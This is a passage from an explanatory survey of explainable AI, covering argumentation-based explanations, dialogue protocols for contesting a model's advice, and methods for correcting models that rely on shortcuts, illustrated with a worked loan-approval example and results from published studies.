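A trained model usually contains no arguments, so someone has to derive them from its structure. Rago, Li and Toni (2023) note in *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* that the graph may be an abstraction of the model or the basis of the model itself. An abstraction can go wrong even for a model as simple as the loan formula. Suppose a designer turns each attribution into an argument for or against approval, with the size of the attribution as its strength. Another applicant has an income of 60, a debt of 5 and one missed payment. Compared with the average applicant, her income and her debt each add 0.2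 to her score, and the missed payment subtracts 0.4. These cancel out, so she gets the average score of 0.1 and is approved.

In the graph, the two supporting arguments combine to 1 − 0.8 · 0.8 = 0.36, slightly less than the attacker's 0.4. If approval starts from a neutral 0.5, its final strength is 0.5 − 0.5 · 0.04 = 0.48, which means refusal. An officer reading the graph would see reasons for the opposite of what the model advised. Adding up the strengths would fix this case, but a more complicated model would need a more complicated rule. The only way to know whether the graph and the model agree is to run both on many cases.

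When a model consists of rules, less of its reasoning has to be reconstructed to explain its output. *A proof of concept on dialogue games for explainable artificial intelligence* presents a dialogue game that explains the output of an interpretable rule-based classifier, so the rules the classifier applied can serve as the reasons in the explanation.

The newest source of arguments is a language model. Freedman and colleagues (AAAI 2025) use one to check whether claims are true. The model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it also writes an argument for and against each of those, which makes seven arguments counting the claim. The same model then rates how convincing each argument is, and the ratings become base scores. DF-QuAD uses these scores to compute the strength of the claim, and the system answers "true" if that strength is above 0.5, a threshold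 the researchers didn't tune.

One example is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The language model classified the claim as false when asked directly, but the system rated it true, with a strength of 0.75, after weighing a supporting argument scored 0.85 and an attacking argument scored 0.70. If the claim had started from a neutral 0.5, those arguments would have raised it only to 0.575. To reach 0.75, it must have started at about 0.71, so the arguments added roughly 0.04. Most of the final strength therefore comes from the language model's initial confidence in the claim, which the argument graph does not explain.

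The accuracy results suggest that this unexplained starting score matters in general. Each dataset had 500 claims, half of them true. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the version with one argument on each side.

| Language model and claims | Direct question | Step-by-step reasoning | Arguments, neutral start | Arguments, estimated start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, common misconceptions | 78 | 79 | 74 | 81 |
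| GPT-4o mini, multi-step questions | 77 | 75 | 66 | 74 |
| GPT-4o mini, medical exams | 74 | 72 | 62 | 71 |
| GPT-4o, medical exams | 85 | 85 | 74 | 83 |

Letting the language model estimate the starting score added 7 to 9 percentage points. With a neutral starting score, where the verdict depends only on the arguments, the system always did worse than asking the model directly. The deeper version showed the same overall pattern. These language models are now far behind the best, and stronger ones may write and rate arguments better, but the gap remained even with the more capable GPT-4o.

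Freedman and colleagues call the explanations faithful, and they are faithful about the last step, because the verdict follows from the graph by arithmetic that anybody can repeat. By contrast, when a language model writes out step-by-step reasoning, its final answer need not follow from the steps. But the graph doesn't explain why the language model wrote those arguments or rated one at 0.85. It also explains only the combined system, not why the same language model gave the opposite answer about Kepler when asked directly.

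### Rules for the conversation

A graph shows which arguments stand at a given moment, but not who may speak next or when an explanation has succeeded. Douglas Walton, a philosopher of argument, proposed a model with two dialogues, which Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) describe in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. In the first dialogue, one party explains something to the other. The parties then shift to the second, the examination, to evaluate whether the explanation succeeded. A loan interface built this way might finish by asking the applicant what the model would advise if her record were clean. Her answer to this small simulation task would reveal more about her understanding than a nod would.

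Madumal and colleagues found Walton's model too idealised, so they derived one from real conversations. They hand-labelled 398 explanation dialogues from journalists' interviews, chatbot logs, question-and-answer sessions on Reddit and transcripts of the US Supreme Court. People often broke off to argue about an explanation and then returned to it, so the resulting protocol nests an argument dialogue inside the explanation dialogue. The conversations between people and chatbots contained hardly any arguing.

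In a test of the protocol, 14 people played *Ticket to Ride*, a railway-building game, with help from a program that predicted the opponent's plans from eye movements and past moves. The program made the predictions, but a hidden researcher worded its messages. In one dialogue, the program predicted that the opponent would build towards Houston, and the player objected that the opponent was going to El Paso. The program accepted this and revised its prediction.

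Of 101 dialogues, 96 fitted the protocol. In the other five, moves overlapped in ways the protocol didn't allow, such as a player starting an argument before the previous exchange had finished. But the hidden researcher was following the protocol, so half of each conversation was bound to fit. The study shows that people can talk in this pattern without much trouble, but it didn't measure whether players understood the predictions or won more often.

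*Tell me more* (2024) uses the same formal framework to define three kinds of follow-up, which complement, replace or validate an explanation. Follow-ups that validate are the most interesting for decision support because they give users something to check the first explanation against.

Castagna, McBurney and Parsons proposed the Explanation-Question-Response (EQR) protocol so that one protocol would cover explaining, questioning and arguing without switching between dialogues. EQRbot takes its name from an early sketch of the protocol, but the bot and the protocol differ on the points that matter most to a user.

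| | Madumal and colleagues | Explanation-Question-Response | EQRbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user can do | Ask, acknowledge, follow up, argue | Ask, deny, state, concede, reject | Type a context and a request |
| Commitments | Undefined | Public record of what each side must defend | None |
| Sign of understanding | The user acknowledges the explanation | Follows from terms agreed beforehand | The user is satisfied |
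| Ending | After an explanation or acknowledgement | One side runs out of moves and leaves | When the user is satisfied |

A commitment is an obligation to defend what one has said or take it back, whether or not one believes it. Without commitments, a chatbot could refuse the applicant because of a missed payment and, when she disproved that, cite her debt as if it had been the reason all along. Madumal and colleagues left commitments out because they couldn't observe any in the transcripts.

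Under the Explanation-Question-Response protocol, the loan dispute would start with the bank stating its refusal and the reason. The applicant has to question or deny this, since accepting it at once would make a dialogue unnecessary. She denies it and says the bank made an error. The bank rejects her answer because no error is on record. She rejects that and produces the letter. The bank has no reply left, so it must concede and leave, and she wins. If it had refused to concede, the result would have been a draw, which counts as a rational disagreement.

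Two rules keep the dialogue short. The first is that after each of the bank's turns, its explanation must stand against the challenges made so far, and after each of the applicant's turns, there must be a challenge that the bank has yet to answer. The second is that the applicant can't repeat a challenge the bank has already answered, since otherwise the dialogue might never end. The drawback is that every question counts as an attack, so an applicant who only wants to know what a missed payment is would have to ask in the form of a challenge.

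Castagna and colleagues prove that the explainer wins or draws exactly when the original explanation belongs to an admissible set, meaning a set that defends all its members and whose members don't attack each other. This ties the result of the conversation to Dung's theory, but admissibility is a fairly low standard. When the bank's files and the letter attacked each other, the grounded extension was empty, yet {A, C} was admissible. The bank could therefore get at least a draw when defending a refusal that the more cautious grounded rule would not accept.

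They also argue that any dialogue the explainer wins is exhaustive and transfers understanding. The first claim holds because the explainer has answered everything the other party asked. But the applicant in the loan example who misread her attributions did not know she was missing anything, so she would ask one question and concede, and the dialogue would still count as exhaustive. The second claim assumes that both sides agreed beforehand on what the terms mean, and a lay user often lacks that shared understanding. They tested neither claim on people.

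EQRbot implements much less than the protocol specifies. It opens with a long explanation that names the treatment, the guideline behind it and the expected benefit. If the patient wants more, it asks for a context and a request, then returns the stored explanation that shares the most words with them. In a sample conversation, a pregnant patient with a fever from COVID-19 receives a recommendation for paracetamol. When she asks about alternatives, EQRbot replies that paracetamol is the most suitable choice because of her pregnancy.

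EQRbot's makers offer a proof that this procedure returns the right information. The proof deals with mismatches by letting the patient repeat her request until she is satisfied, but this fails if she doesn't recognise a wrong answer. EQRbot also can't change its stored explanations during a conversation. Nothing the patient types enters the graph, so she can question the advice but cannot contest it.

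### When the model and the user disagree

ArgChat, a chatbot for debating set topics, does let users add to the graph. Each message must attack or support an argument already in the conversation. The software looks for a stored argument that matches the message, and adds a new one if nothing fits. It then picks a reply using a formal rule for which arguments are acceptable. As with typed questions, a wrong match would attribute to the user something they didn't say.

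ArgChat keeps one graph for the conversation, but a user and a model may have different arguments and weight the same ones differently. Rago and colleagues give each side a private graph and let the two exchange attacks and supports until they agree or stop without agreement. Each side adds what it receives to its own graph and assigns its own base score.

In their worked example, the machine gives a recommendation a base score of 0.7, but the arguments in its graph lower the strength to 0.336, so it is against the recommendation. The human's graph gives a strength of 0.712, so she is in favour. The machine then presents another argument for its side, and the effect depends on how much she trusts that argument. If she gives it a base score of 0.2, the strength in her graph falls only to 0.648 and they still disagree. If she gives it 1, the strength falls to 0.432 and she changes her mind.

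On her turn, the human may do better with a weaker argument than with her strongest one. Her strongest argument, with a strength of 0.6, attacks one of the machine's reasons but raises the machine's figure only to 0.42. A weaker one, with a strength of 0.5, supports a reason in favour and raises the figure to 0.546, which is enough to change the machine's position.

Rago and colleagues tested several ways of choosing arguments by simulating 1,000 disputes for each, with randomly generated graphs and base scores. The simulated humans in this table gave less weight to what the machine told them, to imitate confirmation bias.

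| How the machine argues | Weight it gives to the human's arguments | Disputes resolved (%) | Machine's view prevailed, of those resolved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to four reasons at once, human silent | none | 8.6 | 100 |
| Its strongest argument each turn | 0 | 18.8 | 79.3 |
| Its strongest argument each turn | 0.5 | 42.2 | 31.5 |
| Its strongest argument each turn | 1 | 55.5 | 20.4 |
| The argument it expects to work best | 0.5 | 48.4 | 41.5 |

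The setup in the first row is close to a static explanation, and it seldom resolved disputes. Two-way exchange resolved many more, but mostly because the machine conceded. When the machine began to give the human's arguments full weight, the share of all disputes in which it persuaded the human fell from about 15 per cent to 11. Choosing arguments by their expected effect raised that share to 20 per cent.

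The simulation has no right answers, so it cannot show whether these results are good. It counts a dispute as resolved even if the loan officer gives way to a mistaken machine, or the machine to a mistaken officer. In practice, a bank would have to decide how much weight an applicant's arguments deserve before knowing whether they are true. Rago and colleagues used one fixed weight for everything the human said, and they mention that a designer might set it by the person's expertise. Setting it that way has a drawback when a payment is lost, because the applicant may know nothing about lending and still be the only person who knows that she paid.

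### What a challenge is certain to do

The strongest formal results concern the effect of a challenge. In DF-QuAD, an argument counts against a claim if the path between them contains an odd number of attacks, and for it if the number is even. The letter is three attacks away from the refusal, so it counts against the refusal. Freedman and colleagues prove that adding an argument against a claim, or raising its base score, can never strengthen the claim, and that an argument in favour can never weaken it. Submitting the letter therefore can't harm the applicant's case. There would be no such guarantee if she typed the same objection to an ordinary language model.

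The letter would still have no effect if the bank gave every customer's claim of an error a base score of 0. It would defeat "no error is on record", but removing that attack couldn't raise the claim above 0, so the refusal would stay at 0.8. If the applicant had instead entered the letter as support for her claim, the claim would have risen to 0.4 and the refusal would have fallen to 0.48. She would need to understand the graph fairly well to know where to enter her evidence. Freedman and colleagues note that another rule, quadratic energy, meets stricter versions of their two conditions, in which a challenge must change the result.

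A guaranteed effect also doesn't guarantee a better answer. In one of their examples, the system wrongly judged a claim to be false. A user who spotted a fallacy in the attacking argument cut its base score from 0.9 to 0.5, and the verdict changed to true. The same edit would just as easily have made a correct verdict wrong. Users gain control over the answer, but using it well depends on telling good arguments from bad ones, so the discrimination problem now applies to the reasons behind the advice rather than the advice itself.

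Larger graphs make this harder. If every point had one argument for it and one against it, the first five layers below the claim would contain 62 arguments in total. Freedman and colleagues suggest using attributions or counterfactuals to find the few that matter most, so that people can check those by hand. The user would then be reading a static explanation of the graph, and would be as likely to misread it as any other static explanation.

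Very little of this work has involved people. Freedman and colleagues only plan a human evaluation, and Rago and colleagues simulated theirs. *A proof of concept on dialogue games* reports an evaluation with people, but it covers how the game handles the diversity of possible explanations, not whether people make better decisions. In a seven-day pilot, people used the CONSULT system with and without Connie, an earlier chatbot for it. They managed to use the system but missed the natural flow of a conversation with their doctor.

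Castagna and colleagues plan a two-week study of Connie's successor, EQRbot, which will record how often patients start a conversation, how long it lasts, what they ask and how satisfied they are. The recommendations will all be treatments that the patients have already tried safely. This precaution is sensible, but it means the study can't show whether arguing with the system helps anybody reject bad advice.

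## How does a model learn from a user's correction of its explanation?

When an applicant wins a dispute about her own loan, the model may remain unchanged and could apply the same bad reason to the next applicant. Explanatory interactive learning aims to fix the model itself by having users correct its explanations and then training it further to match those corrections.

Correcting a model's explanations is mainly a way to fix a model that is right for the wrong reason. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from plant science. A neural network learned to distinguish healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with a fungus, with 99 per cent accuracy. Its training images showed discs cut from the leaves, lying on a nutrient jelly called agar, and captured many more wavelengths than a colour photograph.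 The accuracy was suspicious because only about half of the infected samples had visible symptoms. Heat maps of the network's explanations showed that it recognised infected leaves by the agar around them.

### Why correct labels are not enough

A biologist who reviewed that network's answers would have found hardly any to correct. More images from the same laboratory would not have helped either, because the disease and the altered agar would have appeared together in those too.

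Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built a dataset of images that are each a grid of 25 coloured pixels. In one class, the four corners share a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all differ in colour. In the other class, neither is true. Either rule classifies every image correctly, so a network cannot learn from labels alone which one it should use, however many labels it is given. Their network always learned the corner rule.

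Suppose the bank adds a fourth input to the loan model, which is 1 for people who applied on an old paper form and 0 for people who applied online. Of 50 past borrowers who used the paper form, 30 failed to repay, compared with 20 of 50 who applied online. The difference comes from one careless branch, now closed, that was the last to use paper. After retraining, the new input has a weight of −1. If our applicant used the paper form, her score falls from −0.6 to −1.6. The advice is still to refuse, but it now rests partly on the form she used, which has no bearing on whether she will repay.

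An officer who noticed this could set the weight to zero. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes EluciDebug, an early tool of this kind that sorts email and lets users raise or lower the importance of each word. A neural network has no single weight for agar, so the correction has to be made through training.

### Turning a correction into training examples

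*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) proposes a loop in which the model picks a case, predicts its label and explains the prediction. If the label and the reason are both right, the user does nothing. If the label is wrong, she corrects it. If the label is right but the reason is wrong, she marks the inputs that the explanation wrongly identified as relevant. The model then trains on the enlarged data and picks another case.

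CAIPI uses LIME to generate its explanations. When a user marks an input as irrelevant, CAIPI creates new training examples by copying the case, keeping its label and changing the value of that input. For example, a past borrower had an income of 50, a debt of 8 and one missed payment, applied on a paper form, and failed to repay. If the officer marks the form as irrelevant, CAIPI adds a copy of the record in which the borrower applied online and still failed to repay. The two records differ only in the form and have the same outcome, which is evidence that the form doesn't matter.

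One such copy has little effect. If the officer marked the form for ten of the paper borrowers who failed to repay, the failure rate among online applicants would rise from 40 to 50 per cent, against 60 per cent for paper applicants, halving the misleading difference. The difference would disappear if all 100 records got a copy with the other form.

CAIPI can choose the new value at random, use a fixed alternative, or take it from other training examples with the same label. The last option would fail here because 60 per cent of borrowers who failed to repay used paper, so values drawn from that group would reproduce the correlation the officer was trying to remove.

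Teso and Kersting tested the copies on small pictures of clothing. They added a grey patch to a corner of each picture. The patch's shade indicated the type of clothing in the training data but was random in the test data. Without corrections, a neural network classified 98 per cent of the training pictures correctly but only 48 per cent of the test pictures. Adding one copy of each training picture with a randomised patch raised test accuracy to 82 per cent, and adding three copies raised it to 85 per cent. However, a program made the corrections, and it corrected every training picture without mistakes.

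Corrections also work only if the model can represent the right rule. On the coloured grids, they had little effect on a linear classifier that tended to spread its weight over many inputs. A classifier that favoured a few inputs moved towards whichever rule the corrections supported.

### Penalising the wrong reason

Ross and colleagues change what training tries to minimise and leave the data alone. Their "right for the right reasons" loss is

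L = prediction error + λ · Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d · ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)²

plus a standard penalty on large weights. Here Aₙ_d is 1 if the user marked input d as irrelevant for case n and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability of class k. The derivative, or input gradient, measures how strongly a small change in the input would move the predictions. The second term therefore grows when the model is sensitive to something the user has marked, and λ sets how much that counts.

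For a model with two classes, such as the loan model with its score turned into a probability of repayment p, the sum is log p + log(1 − p). If the marked input has weight w, the gradient is

(1 − p)w − pw = (1 − 2p)w

Our applicant's score of −1.6 gives p = 0.168. With w = −1, the gradient is −0.664 and its square is 0.44. Training is meant to reduce the squared gradient by shrinking the weight. It can also do so by moving p closer to 0.5, which only makes the model less confident, but the prediction error usually counteracts that.

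At p = 0.5 the gradient is zero whatever the weight. An applicant with an income of 89 and otherwise the same details scores −0.04, so the model would refuse her. Online she would have scored 0.96, a clear approval. She is refused only because she applied on paper, yet the squared gradient is just 0.0004. This does little harm in the loan model, because everyone shares one weight and the penalty on confident cases shrinks it for her too. A neural network can respond to the same input differently in different cases, so the penalty on confident cases need not reduce the paper form's effect on hers.

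Many interactive learners select the most uncertain cases for review, where p is close to 0.5. Marks on those cases add almost nothing to this loss, so an officer would do better to review some confident predictions. Ross and colleagues also tried penalising only the log probability of the predicted class, which avoids the zero at 0.5, and found it comparable but slightly less stable.

Choosing λ is also hard. The usual method is to pick the value that gives the best accuracy on held-out data, but those data contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend making the two terms about equal in size. For our applicant, if she fails to repay, the prediction error is 0.18, so λ would be about 0.4. In most of their own experiments, they set λ to 1,000.

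They tested the loss on handwritten digits with grey patches like those in the clothing pictures. The patches cut test accuracy from 96 to 55 per cent, and penalising the network for relying on them restored it. On the coloured grids, the network switched to the other rule after they had marked about 1,000 images, or 5 per cent of the data. Fifty marked images were enough if every round of training included some.

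When nobody knows the right reason in advance, Ross and colleagues train a model, mark the inputs it was most sensitive to, and train another that has to rely on other inputs. After a few rounds, an expert can choose among models that are about equally accurate for different reasons. On the digits, the second model no longer depended on the patches, but some later ones did.

### What the tests found

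For the sugar beet leaves, a biologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction. Schramowski and colleagues marked everything outside the leaf in every image and retrained with a version of the loss that penalises highlights in the marked area of the Grad-CAM, a heat map taken from a late layer of the network. Accuracy fell from 99 to 95 per cent. A drop is expected when the test images contain the same shortcut, because the shortcut helps the model classify them.

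The researchers had no images without the shortcut, so they made some by replacing the background. When they filled it with the average colour of the whole image, the original network got 50 per cent right, no better than guessing, and the corrected one got 82 per cent. When they used the average background colour, the figures were 81 and 87 per cent. The correction helped both times, but how much it helped depended heavily on how they filled the background. A second network, trained on ordinary colour images, still relied partly on the background under every setting they tried.

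*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods. The table gives their results on clothing pictures with grey patches and on photographs of skin lesions, some with coloured patches beside the lesion. The last three columns show how much of the patch area each kind of explanation highlighted, so lower is better.

| Method | Clothing accuracy (%) | Skin accuracy (%) | Patch, input gradients (%) | Patch, Grad-CAM (%) | Patch, LIME (%) |
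|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 58.3 | 88.4 | 33.2 | 35.2 | 63.6 |
| Penalty on input gradients | 89.4 | 88.1 | 16.6 | 27.4 | 58.9 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 78.6 | 88.4 | 11.9 | 0.9 | 34.7 |
| Penalty on influence functions | 87.6 | 80.3 | 17.2 | 28.5 | 58.0 |
| Penalty on contextual decomposition | 76.7 | 87.9 | 25.5 | 5.4 | 67.4 |
| Reward for looking at the object | 58.2 | 87.7 | 31.1 | 22.0 | 60.9 |
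| Altered copies, as in CAIPI | 87.7 | 87.5 | 32.7 | 36.6 | 61.5 |

Without any patches, the same network scored 89.1 per cent on the clothing. Penalising input gradients and adding altered copies therefore recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, while rewarding the network for relying on the clothing recovered none.

No method improved accuracy on the skin images. The explanations improved only in part, though Friedrich and colleagues still count the corrections as a success because of this improvement. The altered copies barely changed the highlighting, and one of the penalties reduced it sharply in Grad-CAM but raised it slightly in LIME. The test also could not detect much of the benefit they were looking for, because they had removed the images with coloured patches from the test set. A network that treats a patch as a sign of a harmless lesion may still classify images without patches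 well. Adding patches to images of cancer would have been a more direct test.

They also varied the quality of the feedback. When the marks covered only the top half of each patch in the clothing pictures, penalising input gradients still raised accuracy by 24 points, compared with 31 for complete marks. The gain from altered copies fell from 29 points to 3, because the model could still predict the label from the lower half of the patch. The penalty on contextual decomposition (another attribution method) raised accuracy by 18 points when the marks were correct and by 12 when they covered an arbitrary, harmless part of the picture, so most of its benefit did not depend on the user's knowledge. Studies of this kind need a control with arbitrary marks, since any extra penalty may improve a model a little.

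### When the explanation changes and the behaviour does not

A penalty on explanations can fall to zero while the model still uses the shortcut. The input for applying on paper is either 0 or 1, and a neural network's output could follow an S-shaped curve that is flat around both values and steep in between. The gradient for that input would then be zero for every real applicant, and so would the penalty, but applying on paper could still lower someone's score by a full point.

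Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) analyse this problem mathematically in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*. A gradient penalty flattens the model's response to the marked inputs only at the training cases, so it removes a shortcut everywhere only if the model is smooth enough for that flatness to extend between them. Forcing that much smoothness can make the model less accurate. They propose changing the marked inputs during training and requiring the model to give the right answer even under the most damaging change. For the form, the model would have to give the right answer with both 0 and 1.

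Changing the irrelevant inputs during training works less well when there are many of them, such as thousands of background pixels. Heo and colleagues analyse a simple case with random changes, in which one relevant input tracks the answer with some noise and D irrelevant inputs match it exactly in the training data. The relevant input gets a share K/(K + D) of the total weight, where K is larger when that input has less noise. With K = 10, its share is a half with 10 irrelevant inputs and a tenth with 90. Combining these changes with a gradient penalty worked best and cut errors by 20 to 90 per cent compared with the best earlier method.

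A model can also perform well when its explanation suggests that it relies on the wrong feature. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks to count crosses in images where a box in one corner revealed the answer, then reversed the meaning of the box. A network trained on images with everything except the crosses scrambled still performed well after the reversal, although its heat maps highlighted the box. On medical images, methods that discouraged networks from using areas outside the expert's marks improved results on data from a different distribution. But the networks whose heat maps best matched those marks did not reliably perform best on new data.

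A clean heat map is therefore weak evidence that the model has been repaired. The officer can get better evidence by switching the form from paper to online in a what-if tool and checking that the score does not change. This check matters because people treat a wrong reason as a warning. In an online questionnaire, Schramowski and colleagues showed 106 people a simulated learner, and those who saw wrong explanations did not forgive those explanations even when the predictions had become accurate. If a correction fixes only the explanation, people lose that warning while the model is still faulty.

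A model can also replace one shortcut with another. When Friedrich and colleagues penalised a model for relying on the coloured patches in the skin images, the new heat maps highlighted dark corners in the photographs, which nobody had marked. They present this as a benefit because the correction exposed an unknown problem, and it is a benefit if someone checks the new heat maps. In the loan model, removing the form might shift weight to the applicant's postcode, which also identifies customers of the closed branch. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, a 2024 survey, cites a similar finding that reducing reliance on one shortcut increases reliance on others.

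Feedback on a few cases may not carry over to the rest. Most of these experiments used masks that a program applied to the whole training set, which is possible only if the shortcut is already known and easy to describe. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that many repair methods across the field also need somebody to identify the shortcut first. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (2025) describes earlier algorithms that learn from a teacher who points out features. These algorithms have a proven limit on the learner's mistakes, but the limit depends on how often the teacher breaks the rules of the exchange. Finding out whether people can supply good corrections requires studies of people.

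### Correcting concepts instead of regions

Some wrong reasons, such as relying on an object's size, don't correspond to a separate region of the image. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, studied a classifier of ovarian follicles in rats. The stage of a follicle depends on its layers of cells, but growing follicles also tend to be larger, and the classifier relied on size. A heat map would highlight the follicle whether the classifier used cell layers or size, so a biologist would have no wrong region to mark.

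In one method, software creates a counterfactual image by altering the original until the classifier changes its answer. The teacher then says whether the real class has changed. If the only difference is a larger follicle, for example, the class is the same, so the altered image joins the training data with its original label. A loan officer could correct a model in the same way. If changing an application from paper to online changes the model's advice to approval, she can say that the applicant is no more likely to repay than before.

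Accuracy on the follicles, averaged over groups with and without the shortcut, rose from 65.9 to 83.9 per cent. The best competing method reached 79.8 per cent. But in most of the experiments the teacher was another model, trained on data without the shortcut. Bender and colleagues tried a human teacher only on simple images of squares, where the person also improved the classifier. With a teacher who answered at random, the classifier did no better than chance, so the gains came from the feedback and not from the extra images. The method also depends on good counterfactuals. When Bender and colleagues tried three older ways of generating them on tissue slides, one left accuracy unchanged and the other two lowered it.

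Another way to correct such faults is to give the model named concepts. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image for concepts such as "hooked beak" or "beach", then predicts the label from those scores. Users can reject a concept outright. Friedrich and colleagues give the rule "never use the shape of this object" as an example of such feedback, from *Right for the Right Concept* (2020). The inputs to a model like the loan formula are already concepts.

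*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) shows that deleting a concept is not enough. Six people removed background concepts from two models that distinguished waterbirds from landbirds. The table shows each model's accuracy on the group it classified least accurately, such as waterbirds photographed on land.

| | PIP-Net (%) | Post-hoc CBM (%) |
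|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9 | 25.8 |
| Concepts removed | 74.4 | 13.9 |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 72.5 | 33.2 |
| Removed, then retrained with CBDebug | 79.4 | 51.9 |

After ordinary retraining, the second model had learned "water" and "bamboo" in place of backgrounds that users had removed, such as "beach" and "forest". The training data had not changed, so backgrounds were just as useful for prediction as before.

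The CBDebug method changes the training data. It measures how strongly each image shows the rejected concepts and gives more weight to images that go against the usual pattern. To find the weights, it shuffles the labels and compares how often each combination of concept and label occurs in the real and the shuffled data. In the bank example, 30 of the 100 borrowers used paper and failed to repay. Shuffling would leave about 25, so each gets a weight of 25/30, or 0.83. The 20 who used paper and repaid each get 25/20, or 1.25. Both groups then count as 25 people, and using paper no longer predicts repayment. CBDebug also mixes pictures of the rejected concepts into images that follow the pattern.

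The results for the second model varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 16 points for CBDebug, so the size of that gain is uncertain. CBDebug also assumes that a rejected concept is irrelevant for every class, but water, for example, may be a bad reason to call something a waterbird and still help identify a boat.

### Corrections in words

Enouen and Galhotra also let a large language model decide which concepts to reject. On the bird images, accuracy for the worst group reached 58.3 per cent, about as good as with the human choices, given the variation. On photographs of celebrities, accuracy for the worst group rose from 8.7 to 51.3 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 76.2 to 68.7 per cent. A language model can easily tell that a beach is not part of a bird, but it is less clear that it could judge an input such as asthma in the pneumonia model, where the problem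 came from how the hospital had treated its patients.

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) compares explicit and implicit ways of using language directly in training image classifiers. Explicit guidance improved ordinary accuracy and learning from little data more, while implicit guidance helped more where shortcuts strongly affected performance. A user's written objection to one explanation differs from this guidance because it arrives after training and may be wrong.

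With a large model, a user can put the correction in the prompt. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), a benchmark for models that answer questions about images, includes a prompt with a warning that some features may be misleading and an instruction to describe them and then answer without using them. This needs no retraining, but it doesn't change the model, so the instruction has to accompany every question. The model's statement that it ignored a feature is also only another explanation, so a user would have to test it in the same way.

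*Talking Back* (2025) proposes using written explanations in both ways. If the officer typed "the paper form doesn't matter", her comment could change the current reply at once and, after somebody had validated it, become training data for later versions. The system would have to track which comments went into each version of the model. Teso and colleagues' principles for such tools include always honouring what users say and making it easy to reverse. Both are simple when a correction only changes a weight in the loan formula. After a neural network has been retrained, undoing one officer's mistaken comment may mean going back to an earlier version and losing everybody else's corrections since.

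## What happens when real users do the correcting?

Researchers usually simulate the user with a program when they test algorithms that learn from corrections. Teso and Kersting, whose simulated user made no mistakes, note that real corrections may be incomplete or noisy, especially from non-experts, and suggest giving the resulting training examples less weight. Tests with error-free corrections show what an algorithm can do under ideal conditions, not how well it handles users who make mistakes, contradict themselves or don't bother to correct it.

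In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) had 36 online workers teach a simple model to predict whether somebody earned more than $80,000 a year. Each worker labelled 20 cases for an early version of the model and 20 for a later one. In active learning, the model selects the cases people label, and this model selected those for which its predictions were least certain. Twelve participants saw only the case, twelve also saw the model's prediction, and twelve saw the case, the prediction and a chart of the five most influential inputs.

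Participants had practised on 20 cases and could consult income statistics, but only 62 to 67 per cent of their labels were correct for the early model, depending on the group, and 54 to 59 per cent for the later one. A member of the research team who knew the data well labelled 75 per cent correctly.

Real people's mistakes also depend on what the screen shows, unlike a simulated user's. Seeing an explanation, rather than the prediction alone, helped participants who had done well during practice give better labels, but those who had done badly gave worse labels and accepted more of the model's wrong predictions. Each group had only 12 people, so the result needs to be replicated. If it holds, a loan officer who knows little about lending could train the model on its own mistakes.

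Participants who saw explanations wrote 258 comments on them, 45 per cent of which contained too little information to use. The most common request, in 81 comments, was to raise or lower an input's weight. Only 28 asked to add or remove an input or reverse its effect, although the only correction to an explanation that CAIPI accepts is marking inputs as irrelevant.

### Does the model improve?

In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) gave 77 people with little or no programming experience half an hour to improve EluciDebug's message classifier. It sorted messages about hockey and baseball and had learned from ten of them, with 1,185 more available to label. Of the participants, 37 could correct the classifier only by labelling messages. The other 40 could also see which words it used and add words, remove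 them or change how much they counted.

The classifier estimates how likely a word is to appear in messages on a topic as

P(word | topic) = (p + F) / (Σp + ΣF)

Here F is the number of times the word occurs in the topic's training messages, p is the number of imaginary extra occurrences added to F, normally 1, and the sums run over all words. When a user drags a word's bar upwards, p increases. If "ice" has occurred once in the hockey messages, increasing p from 1 to 9 raises its total from 2 to 10, which makes the word almost five times as likely under hockey.

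The table shows averages for each group. F1 combines precision (the share of messages filed under a topic that belong there) and recall (the share of that topic's messages that the classifier finds). A perfect score is 1.

| | Labels only | Labels and words |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Words added, removed or adjusted | – | 61 |
| F1 with a short list of words | 0.77 | 0.85 |
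| F1 with every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Understanding of the classifier, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

Correcting words gave better results than labelling messages, with less work, as long as the classifier used a short list of words. When Kulesza and colleagues let it use every word, the group that could only label messages got better results because it had labelled almost four times as many. The word tools may have distracted people from labelling, since three participants with those tools labelled no messages. A bank already has thousands of repayment records, so its officers' corrections would matter mainly where those records share a flaw, such as the misleading paper form.

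*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) used the same two topics in two experiments with 180 people each. The classifier was right 76.5 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 94.4 per cent in the second. Each participant reviewed 20 emails, and half of the participants saw the classifier's three most influential words highlighted. A third of all participants gave no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected each label, and a third named three words that the classifier should use.

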